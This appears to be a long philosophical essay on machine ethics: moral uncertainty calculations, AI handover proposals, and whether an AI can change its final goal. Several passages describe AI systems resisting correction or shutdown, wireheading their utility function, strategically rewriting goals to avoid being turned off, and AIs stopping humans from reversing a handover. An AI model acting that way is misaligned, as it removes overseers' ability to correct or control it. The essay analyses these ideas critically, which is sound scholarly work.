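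He therefore considers a compromise in which the machine converts the rest of the accessible universe to pleasure and leaves the Milky Way to humans and animals. Someone who prefers this, he thinks, can still place great weight on morality, since a hundred billion galaxies would go to the moral purpose. Haggstrom disagrees. The compromise changes only what happens in the Milky Way, and there it might mean 10²⁴ thriving beings instead of 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. That would dwarf every other immoral act in history, and nobody excuses a murder on the ground that seven billion other people are still alive. (Haggstrom admits to sharing Bostrom's preference all the same.)

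A reader of KatjaGrace's post, diegocaleiro, found it inhuman to refuse people one galaxy, and added that if the universe is infinite, adding a finite amount of good may not change the total. Another reader answered that in that case no finite act would matter. Haggstrom seems to be right under the theory in the example. A hedonistic maximiser cannot treat a loss as small just because a lot remains, so anyone who wants to keep the Milky Way has given up the rule that only the best act is right.

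### If there are no moral facts

Moral rightness presupposes moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. KatjaGrace points out that if realism is false, a machine with this goal would have nothing to do, though its designers could ask it to check and give it something else to do in that case. Bostrom suggests that if the machine thinks it probable enough that no such truths exist, it should fall back on humanity's extrapolated volition or shut itself down. Haggstrom, who is inclined to think that no objective morality exists, would have it shut down or take some default action that people have judged harmless.

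The permissibility variant has only one fallback, a controlled shutdown, but more conditions trigger it. The machine also shuts down if part of its instruction turns out to have no clear meaning, or if people acted impermissibly in creating a machine with this goal.

All these fallbacks need a threshold. A machine that is 60 per cent sure there are no moral facts still assigns a 40 per cent probability to their existence, and if they do exist, shutting down might be seriously wrong.

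### Weighing theories by their probability

A machine that is still looking for the moral truth has to act in the meantime. It faces moral uncertainty, uncertainty about which moral theory is correct, on top of its uncertainty about the facts. The usual proposal is to treat theories as the expected-value formula treats outcomes. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, set it out in a form they take from the philosophers MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord. The machine gives each theory a credence, which is a probability, and the credences add up to 1. Each theory gives each act a number for its choiceworthiness, or how strongly the theory favours it. The expected choiceworthiness of an act *a* is

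EC(a) = Σ C(t) × CW(a, t)

The sum is over every theory *t*, where C(t) is the machine's credence in the theory and CW(a, t) is the choiceworthiness of act *a* under it. The machine chooses the act with the highest EC.

Suppose the care robot's patient refuses a drug she badly needs. The robot could hide the drug in her food (act X) or keep trying to persuade her (act Y). It has a credence of 0.6 in a utilitarian theory, on which hiding the drug is better, and 0.4 in a theory of duties, on which the deception is wrong.

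| | X: hide the drug | Y: keep persuading |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian theory (0.6) | 10 | 4 |
| Theory of duties (0.4) | −50 | 0 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | 6 − 20 = −14 | 2.4 + 0 = 2.4 |

The robot keeps persuading, although it thinks the theory that recommends hiding the drug is more likely to be true. Many people would find this sensible, because they too would avoid an act with a 40 per cent chance of being a grave wrong when the alternative is only somewhat less good.

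Authors differ on what the credences measure. For a machine seeking the truth, 0.4 is the probability that the theory of duties is correct. Szabo and Modgil mostly use it for the share of a population that endorses the theory. The sum is the same either way, but on the second reading the machine uses it to decide how to act for a divided public, which could be wrong.

### Comparing one theory's numbers with another's

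Dividing the second theory's numbers by ten gives X a score of −5 and leaves Y at 0. The theory of duties still ranks Y above X, and it ranks gambles between acts as it did before. It is the same theory in different units, as a temperature is the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit. But X now totals 6 − 2, or 4, against 2.4 for Y, so the robot hides the drug.

The choice switches when the second theory's numbers shrink to 18 per cent of their original size. Neither theory determines how large those numbers should be relative to the other theory's. Utilitarianism provides a way to compare one patient's suffering with another's, and a theory of duties provides a way to compare a lie with a broken promise, but neither provides a way to weigh suffering against lies. Philosophers call this the problem of intertheoretic comparison. In practice a designer would have to choose the relative weights, and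 that choice would determine how the robot behaves in close cases.

An obvious repair is to rescale every theory so that its worst available act scores 0 and its best scores 1. X then scores 1 and Y scores 0 on the utilitarian theory, and the reverse on the theory of duties. Weighted by probability, X scores 0.6 and Y scores 0.4. When two theories disagree about which of two acts is better, this method always follows the more probable theory, so it discards the information about stakes that made the weighing attractive.

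Rescaling the theories' scores also makes the answer depend on acts the robot would never choose. If the robot can also walk away, which the utilitarian theory scores at −50 and the theory of duties at 0, the utilitarian scale runs from −50 to 10. The gap between X and Y on that scale then shrinks from 1 to 0.1. Y now totals 0.94, X 0.6 and walking away 0.4, so the robot switches from X to persuasion (Y).

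If the designer leaves the numbers as they are, a theory with extreme stakes can determine the decision. Suppose the robot moves a credence of 0.001 from the utilitarian theory to one on which leaving a patient untreated, even for an hour, is an almost unlimited wrong. Under this theory, Y scores −100,000 and X scores 0. The change lowers Y's overall score by 100, to about −97.6, while X stays at about −14, so the robot hides the drug because of a theory it considers almost certainly false. Szabo and Modgil call an outcome fanatical when a theory with little credence has such an outsized effect. They note that an absolute prohibition on torture could easily carry a number far larger than any a consequentialist theory assigns. Someone could also steer the machine's choices by persuading it to give a little credence to a sufficiently extreme theory.

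A cap on each theory's scores would stop this. With a cap of −50, the third theory takes only 0.05 off Y, and the robot goes back to persuading. But a designer has to pick the cap, and one tight enough to keep fanatical theories from dominating the choice will also understate the stakes if the true theory is one on which something really is a thousand times worse than a lie.

If there are no moral facts, no act is more choiceworthy than another, so the natural score for every act in the formula is 0. These zeros do not change how the acts rank, so a machine that is 99 per cent sure there are no moral facts will do exactly what it would have done without that doubt. It would never carry out Bostrom's shutdown unless its designers added the shutdown as a separate rule.

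### Machines that handle moral uncertainty

Engineers have tried several ways of combining theories. Szabo and Modgil count Bogosian's 2017 proposal among the early uses of moral uncertainty in AI, along with Ecoffet and Lehman's 2021 work, which applied it to reinforcement learning. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) describes Ecoffet and Lehman's method as a voting system. At each step the moral theories vote using a limited budget of votes, which they have been trained to use, and the machine's credences represent its preference between theories. Voting partly solves the comparison problem, because multiplying a theory's numbers by ten does not give it more votes. It also prevents an extreme theory with little credence from overriding the others. However, a theory with little at stake may still use all its votes on a trivial matter.

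Kolker and colleagues' own planner uses a procedure adapted from the philosopher Sven-Ove Hansson instead of credences or votes. Hansson suggests judging a decision by imagining how one would look back on it from each of its possible outcomes. In one of the paper's examples, a company can make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50 per cent chance of saving lives. If it makes the beauty product, it will regret missing the chance to save lives. If it does the research and fails, it will have nothing to reproach itself for, because the gamble was right at the time.

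For every plan and every way it could turn out, the planner constructs an argument that the plan was acceptable. A moral theory provides an objection that defeats this argument if, by that theory, some other plan had better prospects from the start and could have turned out better. For each theory, the planner calculates the probability that the plan will end in an outcome open to such an objection. The sum of these probabilities is the plan's "non-acceptability", and the planner picks the plan with the lowest sum. People with a say in the system can rank the theories. If the plan is better by a higher-ranked theory, that theory blocks objections from lower-ranked ones. Theories of equal rank represent moral uncertainty.

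The planner never compares one theory's numbers with another's, so it does not need a common unit. It departs from maximising only when theories conflict. When utilitarianism is the only theory, no objection can succeed against the plan with the highest expected utility, because no other plan had better prospects, so the planner picks that plan.

Kolker and colleagues tested it on a dilemma from the ethics literature. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla, who may need it herself. His next delivery is 200 minutes away. In every ten minutes without insulin, Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying and Carla a 0.1 chance. Hal may get caught on the way, and he can leave money behind to compensate Carla.

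| Theories and ranking | Plan | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's welfare and Carla's, equal | Steal | 0.109 |
| Hal's welfare above Carla's | Steal | 0 |
| Carla's welfare above Hal's | Wait | 0 |
| Both equal, plus an equal rule against stealing | Steal | 0.237 |
| Hal's welfare above Carla's, plus a top-ranked rule that allows stealing with compensation | Steal and leave the larger sum | 0.147 |

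Kolker and colleagues think the 0.109 in the top row probably comes from outcomes in which Hal steals the insulin and dies anyway. Their other results suggest that it comes from objections on Carla's behalf, because the figure drops to 0 once Hal's welfare outranks hers, and that ranking blocks only those objections. They also attribute the drop from 0.237 to 0.147 to compensation, but according to their table, the ranking of Carla's welfare also changed between those two runs.

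If Hal waits, his chance of surviving all 20 intervals is about one in 90 million, so almost any method that gives him equal weight will select stealing. The planner took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop, but the problem had only 286 combinations of situation and time. Kolker and colleagues expect computing time and memory to grow exponentially, and recommend the method for small problems that need careful ethical scrutiny.

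To keep the machine from giving away all its owner's money, the extended planner has a budget, interpreted as the cost the machine may incur for moral reasons before it reaches its ordinary goal. This would make the system saleable, but the limit does not come from the machine's moral theories and may well conflict with them.

Szabo and Modgil return to expected choiceworthiness and argue that the credences should change with the situation. In their example, a firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade, can save either a store of insulin in the left room, which many diabetics may need if the blockade continues, or an unconscious patient in the right room. The robot starts with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a duty to help people in immediate danger. But it has little time and computing power, and its forecast about the blockade is unreliable. For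 the left room, Szabo and Modgil therefore multiply the credence in utilitarianism by a reliability of 0.1, which lowers it to 0.06 and leaves the other credence at 0.4. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become about 0.13 and 0.87. For the right room, where the robot knows what will happen, the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

A machine that gives each act its own credences can choose an act that is worse than an alternative according to every one of its theories. Szabo and Modgil prove this for a broad class of methods and illustrate it with act utilitarianism and a version of Hare's two-level theory.

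| Theory | Left room (insulin) | Right room (patient) |
|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.13 × 0 = 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 | 0.87 × 3 = 2.61 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | 2.2 | 2.61 |

The left room is better according to both theories, but the robot goes right. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses in the total. At the University of California, Berkeley, each department admitted women at a higher rate than men, but the university as a whole admitted them at a lower rate, because more women applied to the departments that were hardest to get into. Szabo and Modgil conclude that context matters and that going against both theories is not necessarily a fault.

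The right room seems to win only because two-level utilitarianism gives both rooms high scores, so shifting credence towards the theory for the right room raises that room's total whichever room the theory prefers. If we subtract 3 from both of the theory's scores, its preference stays exactly as strong, but the left room wins by 1.0 to 0. In the ordinary formula such a subtraction never matters, because it lowers every act's total equally. With separate credences for each act, the theories need a common zero as well as a common unit, which makes the comparison problem worse. A simpler remedy would be to leave the credence in utilitarianism alone and have the robot assign a more realistic probability to the blockade ending.

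### Handing moral decisions to reflective AIs

All of these machines work with theories that people gave them, but some writers want AIs to improve on the theories and act on the results. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, the utilitarian blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that humanity should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions. These AIs would study moral arguments and change their values in response. They would pursue whatever is objectively best or, if nothing is, a compromise among the theories that people would accept after ideal reflection. For example, if half of humanity would end up favouring the largest total welfare and the rest would split between two other views, the AI would decide as a parliament with seats in those proportions would.

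Bostrom's fallback has thus survived in a new form, and at least one company has adopted something like it. In a passage the post quotes, Anthropic hopes that its model Claude will follow the true universal ethics if one exists. If not, it hopes Claude will follow a consensus that humanity's moral traditions would grow towards, or, if there is no such consensus, the ideals in Anthropic's own document.

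Bentham's Bulldog expects future AIs to be more virtuous than people, better at difficult decisions, and fast enough to keep up with rapid technological change. The argument also depends on how much is at stake. Philosophers disagree, for example, about whether it is good to add people whose lives are barely worth living. A future that is ideal on one view may therefore have 1 per cent of the possible value, or negative value, on another. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a compromise future would have less than a tenth of the value of the best one, and an unguided future less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. Humans would probably drift into the unguided future, since few people spend much time working out what is best or act on it when it is inconvenient.

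According to the post, before a handover people should have strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming, are good at philosophy, and have stable preferences but still change their minds for good reasons. The AIs should also have proved themselves on smaller decisions, such as running a company.

The condition about philosophy is the hardest to check. Bentham's Bulldog compares a human veto over a wise AI to an amateur's veto over the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion. But an amateur can see that Carlsen wins his games, and there is no comparable way to see that a moral theory is correct. The post proposes surveying professional philosophers and building philosophy benchmarks, which could show whether an AI argues well. They could hardly show that it is right where it disagrees with philosophers, and Bentham's Bulldog expects the most valuable decisions to involve such disagreements.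 The post acknowledges that answers in ethics are hard to verify and leaves most of that problem to a later piece.

Critics of moral rightness had raised a related worry a decade earlier. One reader of KatjaGrace's post, lump1, observed that philosophers test a moral theory by asking whether it leads to repugnant conclusions. People feel repugnance because of their evolutionary history, and a machine without that history might have no way to begin testing theories. If designers supply the intuitions, a superintelligence may need a reason to trust them. Another reader, timeholmes, thought that moral wisdom comes from long experience, especially of failure and suffering, and that nobody can program it. Current language models learn many human moral reactions from human writing, which partly answers lump1 but also makes it harder to tell whether a model has discovered something or is repeating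 its training text.

Putting AIs in charge would take political power away from people. Bentham's Bulldog replies that most future minds will probably be digital, that humans are likely to neglect them, and that AIs in charge could benefit at least billions of beings for every human who loses a vote. This is meant to hold even for someone who doubts that digital minds can be conscious, because there could be so many of them. The same arithmetic let a theory with a credence of 0.001 decide what the care robot did, so a reader who distrusted it in that case has reason to distrust it here. Bentham's Bulldog also argues, though, on other grounds, that democratic participation may matter only for its results.

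The post also suggests that humans keep the solar system and let AIs use the distant universe for moral purposes. This is Bostrom's Milky Way compromise with a smaller region reserved for humans, and Haggstrom's objection applies to it as well. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that serious moral errors might continue there but thinks the trade is worthwhile, since good values would govern almost everything else.

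The post recommends making an early handover reversible in case it proves to be a mistake, with a legal process for humans to take back control. This is hard to reconcile with the comparison to Carlsen. If the AIs are the better judges, people who use that process will usually make things worse, and AIs that maximise the good would have a reason to stop them.

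## Whether a maximiser can choose its own final goal

A maximiser rates every act by the goal it already has, including the act of changing that goal, and it nearly always rates such a change poorly. According to the finality argument, a rational agent will never change its final goal, even if it has the technical means to do so.

### The argument, premise by premise

Omohundro (2008) gave an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives*, claiming that almost all advanced AI systems will tend to protect their utility functions from modification. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this tendency goal-content integrity. Dennis (2020), commenting on Totschnig's paper in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, writes that Yudkowsky and Bostrom both conclude that if a machine keeps the goal it starts with, designers who get that goal right need not fear what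 the machine will later become.

The argument has four premises:

1. The agent does whichever act has the highest expected value by the goal it has now.
2. Changing its final goal is an act, so the agent rates the change in the same way.
3. The agent foresees that after the change it will act on the new goal.
4. An agent that acts on a new goal achieves less of the old one than an agent that still pursues it.

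Keeping the goal therefore has the higher expected value, so the agent keeps it. This argument applies only to final goals. Bostrom expects an intelligent agent to change its instrumental goals routinely as it learns more.

Suppose a machine values nothing but paper clips. It expects to make 100 if it keeps this goal. If it reprograms itself to value art, it expects to make only the 10 it can finish before the change takes effect. The two futures would get quite different scores under the art goal.

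| | Score by the paper-clip goal | Score by the art goal |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the paper-clip goal | 100 | 5 |
| Switch to art | 10 | 200 |

The machine compares 100 with 10 and keeps its goal. If it already valued art, it would compare 5 with 200 and prefer the switch, but it doesn't value art yet. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) makes the same point about a machine that considers giving up paper clips for thumbtacks. That machine needs a criterion for comparing the two goals, and its only criterion at that moment is the number of paper clips.

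The argument applies equally well to more respectable goals than making paper clips. Suppose the flood robot may choose its own value function from the three that its designers might have given it. Each column below shows what the robot would do after adopting one of these functions, and each row scores the results by one of the three.

| Scored by | Adopt "every life counts as one" (try for five) | Adopt "each further life adds less" (try for two) | Adopt "the owner counts as three" (save one) |
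|---|---|---|---|
| Every life counts as one | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Each further life adds less | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.0 |
| The owner counts as three | 2.5 | 1.8 | 3.0 |

Any value function is the best one to adopt when judged by that function itself. If *a* is the best act by V and *b* is the best act by W, then V(*a*) ≥ V(*b*), because no act scores higher by V than *a*. A robot that looks for the best value function will therefore find the one its designer gave it.

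### Orthogonality is a separate claim

Writers often state the finality argument together with the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could be extremely good at all three and have counting grains of sand as its final goal.

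The thesis resembles David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every moral truth and still carry on counting sand. Bostrom does not rely on Hume, though. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, a strong enough desire might outweigh them, or a very intelligent machine might never form them.

Bostrom also considers the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. The man will choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still be an excellent planner, and that the thesis requires nothing more. The reply is fair, but it limits the thesis to skill at planning. Someone who thinks that real intelligence includes some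 sense of what is worth doing can accept everything Bostrom claims about planning and still doubt that a wise machine would make counting sand its final goal.

Armstrong concedes in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent whose goal is to be much less efficient will not stay intelligent for long, and no agent could function with a goal that took five planets' worth of material to write down. Armstrong sets such cases aside and defends the rest of the thesis by considering what a critic would have to believe. The critic would have to name a goal and make the remarkable claim that no efficient machine could have it, even if a whole society spent a million years and vast resources trying to build one.

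Armstrong's version of the orthogonality thesis is about which agents can exist, and he says it doesn't cover how their goals and intelligence might change over time. The finality argument is only about change, so a person can accept either claim without the other. If only orthogonality holds, a highly intelligent machine could have the goal of making paper clips but might later drop it. If only finality holds, machines keep their goals, but highly intelligent ones can have only a limited range of them. The fear that a highly intelligent machine would make paper clips for ever depends on both claims.

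### Which goal scores the future

The finality argument assumes that the agent judges the future by its present goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) presents a mathematical model of what happens when it doesn't. At each step, the agent chooses both what to do in the world and which utility function to use from the next step on. To keep its goal, it picks the same function again. The function gives each step a score between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies later scores by higher powers of a discount factor γ, so that they count for less.

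Everitt and colleagues define three agents. With the numbers from the paper-clip example (which ignore the 0-to-1 scale), they behave as follows.

| Agent | How it scores the future | Keep | Switch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the goal it will have then | 100 | 200 | Switches to art |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, assuming it will go on acting as it does now | 100 | 100 | Indifferent |
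| Realistic | By its present goal, foreseeing that it will act on the new one | 100 | 10 | Keeps its goal |

The finality argument is about the realistic agent. Everitt and colleagues prove that if this agent starts out acting optimally, any change it makes to itself leaves its behaviour just as good by its original utility function. It might rewrite its code to run faster, for example, but not to pursue a different goal. The ignorant agent sees no harm in changing its goal, so it may do so by accident.

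Art is a poor choice of goal for the hedonistic agent, even though the agent is willing to judge a new goal by that goal's own standard. Everitt and colleagues prove that it can do no better than adopt a function that gives every possible situation a score of 1. Its total is then 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.9, the total is 10, the most that any function could give it, and the agent gets this whatever it does. In their example, a program that should be learning chess through a text interface discovers a bug that lets it type in a new utility function. It types in one that makes it perfectly satisfied, and then has no further reason to play well.

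So neither way of scoring lets the agent choose a *better* goal. If it scores the options by its present goal, it keeps that goal, and if it scores each option by the goal it would then have, it picks whichever goal is easiest to satisfy.

Miller and colleagues would probably deny that the chess program changed its final goal. They discuss a similar case, in which a machine tampers with the internal counter that measures its success, and conclude that its designers had mistaken its goal, which was always a high number on the counter. One could likewise say that the hedonistic agent's goal was always to be satisfied later. This reply preserves the finality argument but makes it less informative, because if every change of goal is evidence of a deeper goal that stayed the same, no behaviour could count against the argument.

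Realistic agents have drawbacks too, which Everitt and colleagues list. If the designers made a mistake in the utility function, the agent will resist having it corrected. It may also stop itself from learning. Suppose engineers try to improve a machine's moral views by replacing its utility function with a better one every month. Judged by this month's function, next month's machine will behave worse, so a realistic machine will try to switch the updates off.

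The engineers can avoid this by giving the machine a single function that refers to whatever turns out to be right, as Bostrom's moral-rightness proposal does. Miller and colleagues give a mathematical parallel. A machine whose goal is one thing if a certain conjecture is true and another if it is false can keep the same goal when somebody proves the conjecture, because the goal already covers both cases and only the machine's beliefs change. For the same reason, a machine instructed to do whatever is right does not choose a new final goal when it revises its moral opinions.

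### When the old goal recommends a new one

The inequality V(*a*) ≥ V(*b*) assumes that a goal affects the world only through the acts it leads to. Everitt and colleagues state this assumption explicitly in their model, in which the environment never responds to the agent's changes to itself. But people may well respond if they can see a machine's goal.

Miller and colleagues describe a machine built to make paper clips, which realises that its programmers are likely to turn it off. It could promise to look after their interests, but they would see that it had no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. It therefore rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paper clips and to the programmers' desires, and lets them inspect the result. Suppose the machine could make 100 paper clips if nobody interfered. If it keeps its old goal, it has a 95 per cent chance of being turned off,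 so it expects to make 5. If the new goal makes it safe and it spends half its effort on clips, it expects to make 50, so its old goal gives it a reason to adopt the new one.

The machine's goal does change. Later in the story, it becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paper clips but no longer wants to. It even searches its own memory for a hidden program that might restore the old goal.

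Gauthier's constrained maximiser, which cooperates because agents with that disposition do better, follows much the same reasoning. Omohundro gives a nastier example, in which an agent adds a taste for revenge to its utility function, even though revenge is costly, and shows this to its enemies to deter them. According to Miller and colleagues, such changes generally require that the agent expects to do better by its old function, that it cares how others treat it, and that they can at least partly observe its goals. They predict that an agent far stronger than all others would keep its goal, while one in fierce competition with its equals would end up giving up nearly all of it. (These predictions come from game theory and a fictional story, with no experiment behind them.)

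Bostrom also lists exceptions other than bargaining. An agent might drop part of its utility function because storing that part uses more resources than it is worth. It might also have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion. People do something similar when they decide to have a child. They may not care much for children at the time, but they expect to love theirs for its own sake.

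These exceptions refute the claim that a rational agent never changes its final goal. They are consistent with a more careful claim, that a maximiser changes its final goal only when its present goal favours the change. The machine in the story chose its new goal from several possible ones, but it chose the one that would produce the most paper clips.

### Goals that change by mistake or by design

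Dennis, a computer scientist, objects that the finality argument assumes a perfect reasoner. A perfect model of the world would have to be as complex as the world itself, so every real agent's model leaves things out. The paper-clip machine would never do anything that it believed would change its goal, but it might install a faster planning program that, because of a bug, also changes what it values.

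This is a good reason for designers not to count on a machine keeping the goal they gave it, but it is much weaker evidence that a machine can choose its goals. Everitt and colleagues mention a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer. The rover may behave differently afterwards, but nobody would say it had chosen a new goal.

Dennis also points out that engineers often build systems that don't simply maximise. A system short of time may settle for an act that is good enough, and one that has to be careful may prefer a safe, modest reward to a gamble with a higher expected value. Many planning programs have goals that they either reach or don't, such as "enough paper clips". If ten are enough, the machine in the example can turn to art without any loss, though its old goal gives it no reason to prefer art to gardening.

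For agents like these, it is also less clear what it means for an act to serve a goal. Bostrom makes a related argument that almost any superintelligent agent would have reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that this requires an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and that neither of the main types of account in the literature supports Bostrom's conclusion. This difficulty is harder to avoid for an agent without an explicit utility function. A maximiser that has one can largely avoid it, because it can compare expected values without a separate definition of promotion.

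Dennis also imagines a machine with a hierarchy of utility functions. The top function is to serve humanity, and it selects a lower function, such as making paper clips. When the world has enough paper clips, the top function selects another. Dennis expects Totschnig to reply that such a machine still lacks full autonomy, because it cannot change its top function, but doubts that this reply is decisive. Serving humanity is such a complex goal that the machine would take up and drop a great variety of projects, and many lay people would call it fully autonomous. Philosophers also have not agreed on what autonomy is.

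Lay people's opinions are weak evidence, since they would see only the machine's behaviour. A comparison with human beings would help Dennis more. If people also choose their ends by standards they never chose, either they too lack full autonomy or a machine with a fixed but complex utility function can have it.

### A standard for choosing standards

The philosophical problem is older than computers. To choose the best end, a person needs a standard that ranks ends. If she chose that standard because it was the best, she needed another standard to rank standards, and so on. If the chain goes on for ever, she never gets to choose. Otherwise it either leads back to where it began or stops at a standard she did not choose.

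Many theorists of rational choice accept that the chain of reasons stops somewhere, as the paper-clip machine's stops at paper clips. They take ends as given and study only the choice of means. Bertrand Russell wrote that reason has nothing to do with the choice of ends, and the philosopher Bernard Williams thought there must be at least one reason with no further reason behind it.

In *Choosing Ends*, an essay from 1994, Schmidtz (2008) tries to show that a person can rationally choose even a final end using only ordinary reasoning about means. His example is Kate, a teenager who has no idea what to do with her life but badly wants to settle on a career. She decides to become a surgeon, goes to medical school, and comes to care about surgery for its own sake, which makes it a final end for her. Yet she chose it as a means to having a career, which she already wanted.

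Schmidtz calls an end like "settle on a career" a maieutic end, from the Greek for midwifery, because a person achieves it by giving birth to other ends. Finding someone to love is another. It does not determine whom to love, and a person achieves it by coming to care about someone in particular.

Schmidtz answers the objection that surgery is only a means for Kate if she took it up in order to have a career. He argues that her reason for choosing an end can differ from her reason for pursuing it. He had professional reasons to cultivate a love of writing, but he expects to go on wanting to write after he retires. If Kate had become a surgeon for the prestige and then stopped caring about prestige, she would have lost her reason to operate. But choosing surgery fulfils her wish to settle on a career, so that wish disappears while surgery remains important to her.

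Miller and colleagues' machine fits this pattern fairly well. It chose to care about its programmers to make more paper clips, and afterwards it cared about the programmers for their own sake. Schmidtz's distinction explains how both can be true.

### Whether the regress stops

Kate's wish for a career also needs explaining, and Schmidtz offers three models of how far the explanation can go. In the simplest, all her particular maieutic ends serve one general end, finding something to live for, and she simply has that end. In another, finding something to live for helps her survive, and survival is the end she has by nature. Both models move the regress back without stopping it, since each still rests on something she did not choose.

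In Schmidtz's most ambitious model, ends support one another in a circle instead of a chain. Kate begins with a bare instinct to survive, which would weaken if she had nothing to live for, so she finds things to live for. Once she has them, she wants to survive for their sake. Her survival and her other ends then support each other, and none of them is merely given any longer. Schmidtz compares the original instinct to a launching pad because it starts the process and is then left behind.

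Schmidtz's account seems right about how a person can outgrow the ends she started with, but it is less convincing as a justification. A collector of bottle tops could build the same circle, living for his collection and sustained by it, and so could a torturer. Schmidtz thinks that someone who has justified each part of the circle has justified the whole, but those justifications do not show whether a person outside the circle should adopt its ends.

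Frankfurt (2009) is more modest about what people can choose. In a passage from his 1992 essay *On the Usefulness of Final Ends* that Schmidtz quotes, he argues that a person can ask what her final ends should be only if her will is already fixed in certain respects. Someone who cared about nothing would have no way to begin. Frankfurt adds that what a person cares about can change, and Schmidtz accepts a version of this view.

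Frankfurt also thinks that having final ends is useful to people because it gives them something worthwhile to do. He imagines a life in which the only meaningful activity is pressing a button that does a great deal of good. He thinks this life would be less meaningful than one devoted to a smaller good that took complex and varied work. If so, the best end for a person to have may not be the one with the best results, but a maximiser that ranks ends by their results would choose the button.

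Schmidtz does not think people should maximise when they choose ends either. Any career would satisfy Kate's wish to settle on one, so she has to compare careers in some other way. He suggests asking how much each would give her to live for, which depends on whether it would feel important, suit her talents and be difficult enough to hold her interest. These are rough guides rather than a procedure. If none of her options stands out, the best she can do is pick one and hope to grow into it.

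Her later satisfaction will not prove that she picked well. Schmidtz describes a chess grandmaster who finds chess supremely important partly because he has lost the ability to care about anything else. His choice has made him someone who approves of it, just as switching to art would make the paper-clip machine approve of art. Schmidtz thinks we can still criticise the choice if the grandmaster has less to live for than he might have had.

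An engineer could give a machine a maieutic end of its own. Suppose the machine scores 1 if it has adopted a new final goal by Friday and 0 if it hasn't. The finality argument doesn't rule this out, because changing goals would serve the machine's present goal. But any new goal would score 1, whether it was making paper clips, creating art or saving lives. The machine could choose among them at random, but it would then have no reason for having the goal it picked. Or the engineer could add a rule for breaking ties, such as "prefer the goal that helps the most people", but that rule would then be the standard that the machine did not choose. Kate's talents, fear of boredom and wish to be needed can guide her choice. A machine would have such things only if its design or training had supplied them.

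If Kate tires of surgery after Friday, her old wish to find a career returns and she can choose again. But if the machine has picked "as many paper clips as possible", it becomes a maximiser with a single goal, and it will keep that goal unless changing it would produce more paper clips. So it would get only one free choice, which might be settled by chance. A designer who wanted the machine to keep choosing would have to make sure that its wish to reconsider survived the first choice.

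Schmidtz shows that a rational agent can choose a particular final end, contrary to the simplest form of the finality argument, but not that it can choose all of its standards at once. The regress therefore leads back to whatever the agent cared about at the start. This is less damaging than it sounds, because those initial concerns need not last or determine what the agent ends up caring about.

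Another approach does without a highest standard. Richardson (1994) argues that people can determine their ends rationally, and *Rational Deliberation of Ends* draws on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom to describe a way to do it. A person makes a vague end more specific, choosing the version that fits best with all her other ends. A care robot whose ends are to keep patients safe and to respect their wishes might decide that "safe" means safe from dangers the patient has not knowingly accepted. The two ends then no longer conflict when the patient refuses her drug and understands what she is refusing.

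Fit is also a standard, and the result depends on which ends the robot started with. But a robot with several ends can use some of them to evaluate the others, and over time it might revise every one. The paper-clip machine can't do this because it has only one end.

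## The view that a general intelligence would revise its goals

The finality argument assumes that what a machine wants is separate from what it believes, so it can learn any amount about the world without changing its final goal. Totschnig accepts that existing systems seem to fit this assumption. A self-driving car learns only about traffic, so nothing it learns will change what its goal of driving safely means or make that goal seem pointless. But he thinks the assumption fails for a general intelligence, which would understand the world at large, including its own design and history. Its beliefs would determine both what its goal meant and whether it considered the goal valid.

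Totschnig also discusses two familiar objections to the finality argument. The first is that people sometimes change their ultimate purpose, for example by giving up a political cause to devote themselves to their family. The second is that being able to reconsider a purpose seems to be a sign of intelligence. Defenders of the argument reply to the first that evolution gave people a jumble of drives, not a single final goal. They reply to the second that a machine might value as consistency what people call obstinacy. Totschnig finds these replies plausible enough that he rests his case on the link between goals and beliefs instead.

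### What counts as a paper clip

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, asks what a machine with the goal of maximising paper clips would maximise. It would have to decide whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, clips that snap at first use, and clips in a computer simulation. It would also have to decide whether an object is still a paper clip once the machine has turned all the paper, and everyone who might have used it, into more clips. Petersen thinks the machine becomes considerably less threatening if a clip must have some chance of being useful.

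How much less threatening the machine is depends on what it does while it is unsure. In a design that Petersen discusses and Bostrom favours, the machine gives every possible utility function a probability of being the right one and acts on the weighted average. If it is 70 per cent sure that only usable clips count, the utility function that counts only usable clips gets a weight of 0.7.

| Plan | Only usable clips count (0.7) | Any clip-shaped object counts (0.3) | Weighted average |
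|---|---|---|---|
| Run an ordinary factory | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Turn everything into clips | 0 | 1,000,000 | 300,000 |

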